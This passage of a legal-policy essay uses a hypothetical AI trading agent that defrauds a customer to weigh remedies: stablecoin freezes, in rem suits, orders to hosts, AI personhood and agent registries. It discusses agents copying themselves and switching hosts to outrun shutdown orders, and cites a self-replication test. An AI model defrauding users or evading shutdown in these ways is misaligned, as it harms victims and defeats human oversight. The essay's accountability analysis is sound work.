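A legislature could avoid much of this by requiring builders to give every agent a stop mechanism before launching it. The EU's AI Act requires designers of systems it classes as high-risk to make sure that a human overseer can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Magpie would probably not fall into that class. A judge could also impose such a requirement on one person, for example by forbidding Kemp to launch another agent that nobody can stop.

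Hu and Rong object that such rules are addressed to a person, so they fail if nobody can identify the builder. They would rather build limits into the networks that agents run on, which they compare to a barrier down the middle of a road that works whatever the driver intends. The objection is good when the builder is anonymous, but it does not apply to Kemp, because she is known and has full control of Magpie on the day before launch, and the incapacitation gap opens only after launch.

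To help the trader, the rule would also have to require a way to return the money. Kemp could, for instance, write the program so that it froze all payments and refunded disputed ones whenever two of three named outsiders approved. One might be an accountant and another an officer of the court. None of them could take the money alone, and a judge could order them to act.

Customers would have to trust that no two of the panel's three members would conspire. Hu and Rong ask how a system could yield to legitimate demands but not arbitrary ones without bringing back trusted intermediaries. The panel does bring them back, though with much less power than a founder who holds the key.

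Attestation would help the regulator here. An inspector could compare the measurement with approved code to check that the version of Magpie in the enclave contained the refund rule, and that Kemp had not removed it just before launch.

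## Remedies that need no owner

Magpie has no refund panel, so the trader needs a way to reach its $90,000 without going through Kemp. Courts have long seized ships whose owners were absent, and several companies can stop Magpie or block its money from moving without its key. Both facts count against the pessimist's fourth premise, that there is no way to reach the money without Kemp.

### Suing a ship

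If a cargo ship damages a pier and the pier's owner can't discover who is behind the shell company that owns the ship, she can bring an in rem action, which is brought against a thing and needs no named owner as defendant. In the United States, she files a sworn complaint against the ship itself. If a judge finds that she has a plausible claim, a marshal takes the ship into custody. Shipowners usually turn up quickly, because an idle ship earns nothing, and offer a bond in exchange for its release. If nobody turns up, the court can sell the ship, pay the pier's owner from the proceeds, and give the buyer a title free of earlier claims.

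The court doesn't need the shipowner's name because its power comes from holding the ship. Anyone with a stake in the ship, such as a bank with a mortgage on it, may object in court. But if no shipowner appears, the pier's owner can't recover more than the ship is worth.

These rules cover ships and cargo, not cryptocurrency wallets, but American prosecutors use a similar action, civil forfeiture, to take property connected with crime. The defendant in one Wisconsin case was "Approximately 114,366.044785 Tether (USDT) Cryptocurrency" from an account at the exchange Binance. According to a US Treasury notice in the Federal Register (2026), prosecutors filed the case in November 2024 against more than $5.5 million in stablecoins, which they linked to drug money laundering. In February 2026 a judge ordered the forfeiture by default, as judges can when nobody properly contests a case.

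A forfeiture complaint must describe the property and connect it to a crime. The government notifies the people it knows may have an interest in the property, and usually posts a notice on a website for 30 days. Anyone who wants to object must file a claim stating their interest, under penalty of perjury. Prosecutors must then prove that the property was more likely than not connected to the crime. An owner who knew nothing about the crime can keep the property.

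If Magpie's coins had no owner, the government's case would be easier, since nobody could file a valid claim. Magpie can't file one because a program is not a legal person. Kemp could, but she would have to swear that some of the coins were hers, which would undermine any suggestion that she had nothing to do with Magpie's business.

The trader might still get nothing from forfeiture. Forfeiture can proceed without a conviction but requires a crime, and there may have been no crime if Magpie began cheating without anybody intending it. Prosecutors may also have bigger cases to pursue. One of the smaller suits in the Treasury's notice involved about $584,741, more than fourteen times the value of Magpie's stablecoins. If prosecutors won, the coins would go to the government, and the trader would have to apply for a share as a victim.

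The trader can also sue privately for money that still belongs to them. English judges allow such claims against "persons unknown" who control a particular wallet. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid hackers a ransom in bitcoin, and investigators traced 96 of the bitcoin to the exchange Bitfinex. The judge froze those 96 bitcoin although nobody knew the hackers' names. The claimant does not have to identify the defendants first, but the defendants are still people, so this isn't a true in rem action.

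### Title to coins in an enclave

A marshal can keep a ship at the dock, but a judge who awarded Magpie's ether to the trader could not move it. In 2021 the FBI recovered 63.7 bitcoin of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to hackers. A judge had issued a warrant, but the FBI could move the bitcoin only because it also had the private key.

Title to the ether would still help the trader. A hacker who broke into the enclave could not argue that the ether had belonged to nobody. If the host agreed, the trader could hire an expert to attempt the same break-in lawfully. If Magpie spent the ether, the trader's claim could also follow it, and a host that accepted it while knowing about the judgment might have to hand it over.

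After a public judgment, businesses that check where coins come from would probably refuse Magpie's ether. That could hurt Magpie, which has to pay for its server. Hu and Rong suggest that economic dependencies of this kind could give regulators leverage over agents that nobody controls directly. Magpie could look for businesses that don't check, so the pressure would depend on how many there were.

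A right to money that nobody can move is worth much less than the money itself. If the trader has a 10% chance of ever recovering the ether, a right to $20,000 of it is worth about $2,000, and less after discounting for the wait.

### Coins that a company can freeze

The trader has a much better chance with the stablecoins, because their issuer kept control of them. A stablecoin's smart contract keeps a table of addresses and balances. When Magpie signs a payment, the contract reduces one balance and increases another, unless the issuer has blacklisted an address. DL News' *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime* explains that Tether, the largest issuer, can stop a given address from sending or receiving its coin, USDT. Magpie's enclave could keep producing valid signatures, but the contract would reject the payments.

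Tether can also destroy the coins at a frozen address and issue the same number to someone else. The enclave would still protect the key, but the coins that key controlled would no longer exist.

| Where the money is | Who can act without Magpie's key | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins in Magpie's wallet | The issuer | Freeze them and, in some cases, destroy and reissue them |
| Coins in an account at an exchange | The exchange | Hold them, or pay them out if a court orders it |
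| Coins on a network with an emergency council | The council | Sometimes move them |
| Ether or bitcoin in Magpie's own wallet on the main network | In practice, nobody | Other people can only trace the coins and refuse to accept them |

Issuers often freeze coins. In April 2026, Tether (2026) announced that it had helped US authorities freeze $344 million at two addresses, and DL News put the total Tether had helped freeze since 2023 at more than $4.4 billion. After hackers robbed Binance later in 2026, Tether froze more than $1.5 billion and its competitor Circle froze $823 million, according to *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026). *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (Basis Desk, 2026) reported that the issuers had begun blacklisting balances within an hour, but that more than half of the $6.43 billion stolen remained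 unfrozen.

None of these reports concerns an AI agent's wallet. But the freeze function works on an address, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program holds the key.

### The GENIUS Act

The United States will soon require stablecoin issuers to have this ability. U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) lets a licensed company issue stablecoins only if it has the technology to comply with any "lawful order", and does comply. Exchanges and similar businesses may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin in the United States unless that company also can and will comply. The Act takes effect on January 18, 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

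Magpie got its stablecoins from traders and has probably never dealt with the issuer. A rule the Treasury proposed in April 2026 would still cover such coins. The Treasury reasons that an issuer controls its coins through the smart contract even after they pass to people who are not its customers, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). A licensed issuer must be an American company. A US court could therefore have power over the company that controls the coins, much as it has power over a ship in port.

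It is less certain that the trader could get a lawful order. The Act defines one as a final and valid order under federal law, from a court or an authorised federal agency, that requires an issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its coins. The order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to appeal. Claims for fraud or breach of contract usually arise under state law, so a state judge's ruling for the trader might not qualify. The word "final" might also exclude a temporary freeze, which the trader needs first.

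The Treasury's typical example of a lawful order, quoted by Sullivan & Cromwell, is a seizure warrant, which the trader could not obtain without the authorities. An issuer may still have to obey other court orders under ordinary law, and may choose to freeze coins without a court order. The Act would help the trader mainly by preventing the issuer from claiming that it lacks the technology to freeze them.

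The definition also doesn't mention issuing replacement coins to a victim. If the issuer only burned Magpie's stablecoins, taking them out of circulation for good, the trader would get nothing, and the issuer would no longer have to redeem the coins for $40,000.

### From a freeze to a refund

Getting replacement coins can be slow and expensive. In November 2026, CoinLab's *Tether sought 20% fees to return frozen USDT, Bloomberg says* (2026) described Bittok, which lost $50 million in a 2020 hack. A Tether lawyer had cited a 20% fee for reissuing frozen coins to the company that bought Bittok. At that rate, the trader would pay $8,000 to recover $40,000.

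The trader should also avoid complaining on X before asking for the freeze. If Magpie read the complaint, it could exchange its stablecoins for ether, possibly within a minute, and the issuer would have nothing left to freeze. English judges can grant a freezing order without first telling the other side for much the same reason. The claimant usually has to promise to pay compensation if the order proves unjustified.

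Freezes can also hurt innocent people. If Magpie paid a designer in stablecoins for a logo, the issuer might blacklist her wallet along with Magpie's. Daodu (2026) reported in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the wallets frozen after the hack did not belong to the hackers. According to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses in twelve months, and only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have ever been removed from the list. Most of the rest may well belong there, but the figure suggests that the designer could wait a long time. EMM Legal adds that Tether destroyed more than half of all USDT frozen in 2025.

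### Coins at an exchange

If Magpie sends ether to an exchange to sell it, the exchange holds the key and Magpie has only a balance in the exchange's records. A judge can order the exchange not to pay that balance out. Under a rule from *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1974), English courts can also make a company innocently mixed up in wrongdoing identify the wrongdoer. Most large exchanges check their customers' identities, so the account would probably be in a human's name, and the trader might find another person to sue.

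A cautious agent would avoid exchanges and trade through smart contracts, which don't require an account.

### Ether under the agent's own key

Ether has no issuer, so the trader would need help from the validators, the people whose computers add payments to the Ethereum ledger. The network's rules allow a validator to leave a payment out of a block, so Hu and Rong go too far when they write that a validator who refused particular transactions would break those rules and face penalties. Many validators left out Tornado Cash's transactions after the Treasury blacklisted it in 2022, but the payments still went through when a willing validator's turn came. To stop a payment, a judge would need almost every validator in the world to cooperate, and the GENIUS Act expressly leaves validators out of its definition of a digital asset service provider.

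Ethereum's users have overridden the ledger once. In 2016 a hacker took millions of ether from an investment fund called The DAO, and most users adopted new software that moved the money to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Some refused and kept using the old ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. Ethereum's users would probably not do this again for a trader who has lost $60,000.

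Smaller networks can be easier to override. Arbitrum, which runs on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that can intervene in an emergency. Basis Desk reported that after the Binance hack, the council moved stolen assets without the hackers' private key. The trader should therefore find out which network Magpie's ether is on, though a council that steps in after a multibillion-dollar theft may not do so for $50,000.

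The Treasury can also put a wallet's address on its sanctions list, which makes it illegal for Americans to deal with the wallet's owner. But an agent can create a new address in seconds, and the operators of the sanctioned exchange Garantex allegedly changed wallets daily to avoid detection.

### Orders to hosts and platforms

To protect Magpie's next customer, somebody has to stop the agent itself. If Kemp won't cancel the server, the trader could ask a court to make the host unplug it. But the host has done nothing wrong, so the trader needs a legal basis for the order.

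English judges can sometimes order an innocent company to stop other people from using its services to break the law. In *Cartier v BSkyB*, the owners of luxury brands obtained orders requiring internet providers to block websites selling counterfeits. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the brands had to pay the providers' costs of complying. Unplugging a server is cheap, so the trader might not have to pay much under that rule, but the legal fees would be high.

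In the United States, an order against Kemp also binds anyone who knows about it and acts in concert with her. It is debatable whether this includes a company that only rents her a server. Platforms have further protection. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won an order requiring a former client to delete defamatory reviews from the website Yelp, but the California Supreme Court held that Yelp itself did not have to remove them. Prosecutors have a stronger tool in the All Writs Act, a statute that the US Supreme Court used in *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977) to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled.

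The EU puts more pressure on hosts. Under its Digital Services Act, a hosting company can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal content and does not act quickly. National courts can also order the company to end an infringement.

| Company | What the trader would ask it to do | Likely legal basis | How Magpie might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Switch off the machine | An order against an innocent intermediary, or the host's own terms | Move to another host |
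| Model company | Stop answering Magpie's requests | The same, though it may not know which requests are Magpie's | Use an open-weight model |
| X | Suspend the account | X's own rules, or in the EU an order against illegal content | Post somewhere else |
| Exchange | Hold Magpie's coins and name the account holder | Freezing and disclosure orders | Trade through smart contracts |

Companies often act without a court order, because their terms of service commonly forbid fraud. A well-documented complaint could work faster than a lawsuit and would cost the trader almost nothing.

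These remedies are harder to use if the agent can change hosts. Kemp rents one server, but another builder might let an agent choose from hundreds of machines in dozens of countries. Courts often enforce foreign money judgments but are more reluctant to enforce foreign injunctions, so the trader might need a new order in each country. If an order took three weeks and a move took an hour, the agent could move before the court issued each order.

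Hu and Rong add that anyone can relaunch an agent's open-source code elsewhere without permission. But a fresh copy of Magpie's program would have neither its wallet key nor its X password. To keep its money when it moved, Magpie would have to get the key from its old enclave or from a key service. A judge might therefore do better to pursue whoever runs the key service, if Magpie used one, than to pursue one host after another. The builder could guard against this by spreading the key service across several countries too.

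Orders and complaints against hosts can also harm honest agents. A host can't see inside an enclave to check whether a complaint is true, so its safest course may be to switch the machine off. If the enclave held the only copy of the wallet key, a rival's false complaint could permanently lock customers out of their money. Legislators could require hosts to look inside before they act, but that would defeat the purpose of enclaves for everyone who uses them to protect private data, such as hospitals and banks.

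### The last $20,000

Suppose the trader paid Magpie $60,000 in stablecoins, and Magpie later exchanged $20,000 of them for ether. The $40,000 in stablecoins in its wallet would all be traceable to the trader. If the issuer froze them and a court ordered the issuer to reissue them to the trader, the trader would recover $40,000 and still be owed $20,000. The $50,000 in ether would remain out of reach.

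If the issuer charged 20%, the trader would receive $32,000 and still be $28,000 short. The shortfall would also grow if some of the stablecoins had come from other people Magpie had cheated, because those people would have claims too.

Kemp is the obvious defendant for the remaining $20,000, whether the trader sues her for breach of contract or for deceit. Her $20,000 in savings would be exactly enough if she had no legal bills and the issuer charged no fee. Any partners in the launch could also be liable, as could anyone who received the trader's share of the ether from Magpie knowing where it came from.

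The companies that served Magpie are unlikely to owe the trader anything for the original sale. X and the host presumably knew nothing about it, and the stablecoin's issuer only ran the payment system. If the host ignored a detailed complaint and Magpie cheated somebody else a month later, that victim would have a stronger case against the host, though still a hard one to win.

The trader's lawyers could easily cost more than $20,000, so a quick settlement with Kemp might be worth more than a judgment. If she has no money, the trader has only a claim to ether that nobody can move.

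## Making the agent itself answerable

The trader cannot sue Magpie because a program is not a legal person, though a legislature could make it one. A legal person can own property, owe duties, sue and be sued, and it does not have to be conscious. Companies are legal persons, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River one in 2017. That year the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused, but no such law followed.

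If Magpie were a legal person, the pessimist's fourth premise, that nothing else reaches the agent, would look much weaker. But the trader wants $60,000, and being able to sue Magpie would help only if somebody could make it pay.

### What a judgment against Magpie would be worth

If Magpie were a legal person, it could own the coins in its wallet, so no court would have to decide whether title had passed to Kemp. The trader could sue Magpie by name. Legislators could also require Magpie to have insurance before it trades, as they require drivers to.

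None of this would make the enclave sign a payment, and the issuer can already freeze the $40,000 in stablecoins. Punishing Magpie would be no easier, and Krook finds it unsatisfying in practice to hold agents themselves responsible for crimes.

Giving Magpie legal personality could even leave the trader worse off. At present, a court may treat Kemp as the seller because Magpie cannot be a party to a contract. If Magpie could be a party, Kemp would argue that the trader had dealt with Magpie and not with her. The table assumes that the issuer reissues all the stablecoins to the trader without a fee, and that Kemp has $20,000.

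| Who owes the $60,000 | From the stablecoins | From Kemp | From a bond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp, because Magpie is not a person | $40,000 | $20,000 | None | $60,000 |
| Magpie alone | $40,000 | None | None | $40,000 |
| Magpie alone, after posting a $20,000 bond | $40,000 | None | $20,000 | $60,000 |

The bond helps because someone outside the enclave holds it and will obey a court. It would help just as much if Kemp had posted it and Magpie had never become a legal person.

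Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could protect people from liability when they deliberately launch harmful agents. They prefer a limited form, in which a victim could sue the agent and a court could fine it, order it to stop, and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. The authorities would enforce these duties against the agent's assets. Anyone who materially enabled the launch or profited from it would remain liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards. Under that rule, Kemp would still owe the trader whatever she owes now.

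### Agents that copy themselves

Qu and colleagues worry most about agents that are more independent than Magpie. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that works without real-time human oversight, gets and spends enough money to sustain itself, can move or copy itself so that no single company can easily shut it down, and changes its methods as conditions change.

They expect agents to acquire this independence through four levels. A first-level agent depends on a human sponsor. A second-level agent pays its own expenses but depends on one host. A third-level agent can copy itself to new hosts, and a fourth-level agent can also revise its own strategies and code. Magpie is at the first level because Kemp rents its server. Spore.fun's agents paid for their enclaves and created new agents, but they all relied on Phala, so they reached the second level at best.

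An agent on the third level survives if it starts new copies faster than other people shut them down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

If hosts unplug four copies of an agent a week and it starts five new ones, it keeps running. Copying creates a problem for courts because a judgment against one copy may not bind the others. If Magpie had twenty copies with separate wallets, the trader might win a judgment against one that had no money left.

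The trader could also follow payments through the wallets to a person who profits. Qu and colleagues describe agents whose copies share a wallet with the developer, and others whose copies keep their own wallets but send the developer part of any surplus. They expect such arrangements to appear before fully independent ones, because developers want to be paid.

It is less clear why a developer would voluntarily post a bond. Qu and colleagues concede that legal risk may not deter people who launch agents as experiments, out of ideology or with malicious intent, particularly if launching is cheap. In that case, a compulsory bond would mainly affect developers who were already willing to obey the law.

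### Duties for an agent with no owner

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues consider an agent that pays its own server bills and causes harm years after its owner has died. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent might be able to make contracts and be penalized without being able to vote. They think a society can do this without first settling whether the agent is conscious.

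They considered a simpler rule, requiring every agent to have a human or corporate owner or guardian, but rejected it as insufficient. Owners die, and some hide behind shell companies. The law would still need a way to deal with an agent with no reachable owner, much as courts deal with a ship whose owner never appears.

Their solution is to register the agent itself and make registration a condition of doing business. A court could then cancel the registration even if it could not reach the agent's money. This would work against Magpie because the registration is kept in somebody else's records, where no enclave can protect it. The agent might also have to set aside capital or buy insurance. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner gave a slave to trade with, which also capped the owner's liability.

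The obvious way for a penalised agent to cheat is to copy itself and register the copy under a new name, as dishonest directors close an indebted company and open another. A registrar could compare measurements to catch an exact copy of Magpie, but not a slightly altered one, so it would be better to record the wallet's address as well. The copy could then escape its history only by using a new wallet, and moving money there would leave a trail on the blockchain.

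Registrars could also demand a deposit that the agent would forfeit for misconduct. To deter an agent that cares only about money, the deposit has to satisfy

p × B > G

where p is the chance that the agent loses the deposit, B is its size and G is the gain from cheating. If Magpie can make $60,000 from a fraud and has a 50% chance of losing its deposit, the deposit must exceed $120,000. The prospect of losing future business would reduce that figure, but an honest agent would still have to tie up a lot of money.

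Leibo and colleagues expect agents to register because operating without registration would be hard. The companies that supply the best models could check registrations and refuse to serve unregistered agents, and registered agents could refuse to deal with them too. An agent that runs on an open-weight model, with customers who don't check its registration, might still be able to operate.

A deployer who chose lock-out has a better reason to join. A bond would compensate Magpie's customers for some of the mistakes that Kemp can no longer correct, without giving her back the key.

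### A company with no members

A deployer may be able to get much of this from existing company law. In articles published from 2014 onwards, the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how to put a program in charge of a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of business whose members are not normally liable for its debts. The founder does the following:

1. She sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
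2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the program decides.
3. She transfers the program to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

A model statute used in many American states dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, though no court has settled the point.

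If Kemp had done this, the company would own Magpie's coins, and the trader could sue the company, although nobody would own it. Kemp would have had good reasons to set it up, since it could make contracts and hold property in its own name. Resigning would not end her liability for the launch, and neither she nor the company could open the enclave.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that programs can lawfully control memberless companies, and finds this alarming. He argues that companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage over companies run by people in crime and terrorism. A program could also use a company's name to hide that it was a program. LoPucki adds that programs can control most types of company in most countries, that companies can easily move to another legal system, and that governments often don't know who controls the companies they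 register. If a state banned memberless companies, they might therefore just move elsewhere.

His objection is strongest against a company that nobody can identify as automated. It is weaker against Magpie, whose customers know they are dealing with an AI and know who launched it.

### The algorithmic corporation

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI systems could run but identifiable humans would have to own. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Changes of ownership would take effect only when publicly recorded.

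Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to solve two problems of identification. Victims need to find the humans behind an agent, which the ownership records would allow. Courts also need to penalise the right agent, which is difficult when a task involves dozens of short-lived copies of several companies' models. The proposal avoids counting the copies by giving each A-corp a secure digital certificate. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. Whatever an agent does with these permissions counts as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp cannot argue in its defence that the agent went beyond its job.

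The agents managing an A-corp would have reason to be careful because every agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, whatever they are. If a court takes these resources from an A-corp that cheats, the agents managing it will achieve less. A-corps whose managers choose unreliable helpers should also tend to run out of money.

This argument assumes that a court can take the assets. The law might treat any payment made without the certificate as void, but Ethereum would still process it. Magpie's ether would be no easier to seize after Kemp registered an A-corp. To make the money seizable, the builder would have to put it in an account or a smart contract through which court orders could be enforced, and a court would then need the certificate less.

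The main reward for joining is limited liability. Owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, although courts could make them pay more if they underfunded the A-corp or used it to hide a fraud. Customers might also insist on dealing with an A-corp because they could sue it. But Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary adoption will be enough. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), their restatement of the proposal on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls for compulsory registration in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare.

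Ownership is a further difficulty for a deployer who chose lock-out, because a company's owners can usually replace its managers or close it down. If Kemp owned the A-corp, Magpie's customers would again have to worry about what she might do with the money, unless the company's rules took those powers away from her. A founder who wants to stay anonymous would not join, because her name would be on the register.

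Argentina may test a version of this idea. On May 29, 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run by AI agents. An automated company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name and pay from its own assets for harm its agents caused. *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the draft still required a human in charge.

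The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. CLS Blue Sky Blog replies that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the real danger is their anonymity. It criticises the bill for creating no register of agents, digital keys or duty to disclose owners, because without them a victim may be unable to tell whose agent did the damage.

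Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that a Senate committee resumed work on the bill in August. Later that month, after criticism, the government decided to change the bill, mainly the part on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026).

### States that rule out AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. Neither law specifies who should pay when an agent does harm. A separate 2024 Utah law partly fills that gap by preventing a business accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws from defending itself by blaming generative AI.

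An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property, including digital assets, or managing companies. The owner or user who deployed a system would be responsible for the harm it caused, and its developer could be liable for defects.

The Ohio approach would suit the trader fairly well. Magpie could not claim the coins, and Kemp would struggle to argue that Magpie alone owed the money. But the bill relies on the agent having an owner or user whom the victim can find, so it would do little about the orphaned agents that concern Leibo and colleagues.

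A ban on AI personhood would not necessarily rule out an A-corp or a memberless LLC, because the legal person in both cases is the company. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers would be a more serious obstacle.

### Admission by identity

Governments could also require agents to identify themselves without making them legal persons. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed this in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in September 2026. He thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable, and says some well-funded people have told him they intend to release some.

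Under Ball's plan, every agent would have a permanent identifier, much like a US Social Security number. An agent working for a person could be traced to that person. An agent with no human user would have its own identifier and could trade as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets. Ball would also bar ownerless agents from some activities, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

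Ball opposes a complete ban because it would leave ownerless agents no option but crime, and he compares such a ban to the war on drugs. This is a good argument if honest work pays an agent enough to live on. But he also expects competition among agents to push pay for ordinary online work down to subsistence level, and he thinks crime will sometimes pay much better. The right to do badly paid work would then give an agent that cares only about money little reason to register.

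*Law at the Speed of AI* describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would keep out agents that have no owner. Every agent doing work of any consequence would have to be registered to an identified legal person, who would set the limits of its authority in advance. Before an agent acted, software at each participating business would check its registration and stop it if it had none. If the agent was registered, the software would check the act against those limits, then allow it, block it or refer it to a human.

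Kemp could register Magpie while locked out of its wallet. If Magpie began cheating, cancelling its registration would stop it from dealing with participating businesses, and nobody would need its key. Registration would therefore suit a lock-out better than a scheme that required Kemp to be able to spend the money. In return for access to those businesses, though, she would have to answer for an agent she could not fully control.

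She might avoid much of that burden by registering Magpie to a company with $100 in its account. The trader could then learn from the register whom to sue, but not whether the company could pay. Combining AULA with a compulsory bond, like the one in Werbach's register, would deal with this better. Werbach hopes that legal protections will attract deployers and that the information they supply will make insurance possible, so the scheme can grow without government mandates.

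AULA relies more on businesses refusing to deal with unregistered agents than on rewards, so it works best if most businesses take part. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that AULA's benefits grow with the share of agents that are registered, and that this share falls when unregistered agents multiply. It cites a test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to every machine in an eight-machine network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the test is weak evidence about well-defended networks. Still, an agent that can run on hacked computers does not need to rent one, so it can avoid having to show a registration.

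Magpie did have to rent a server, and it needed an X account to find the trader. If the host and X had both required a registration backed by a bond, Kemp would have had to post the bond or give up the launch. Even if neither had, the trader could have asked Magpie for proof of a bond before sending it $60,000.
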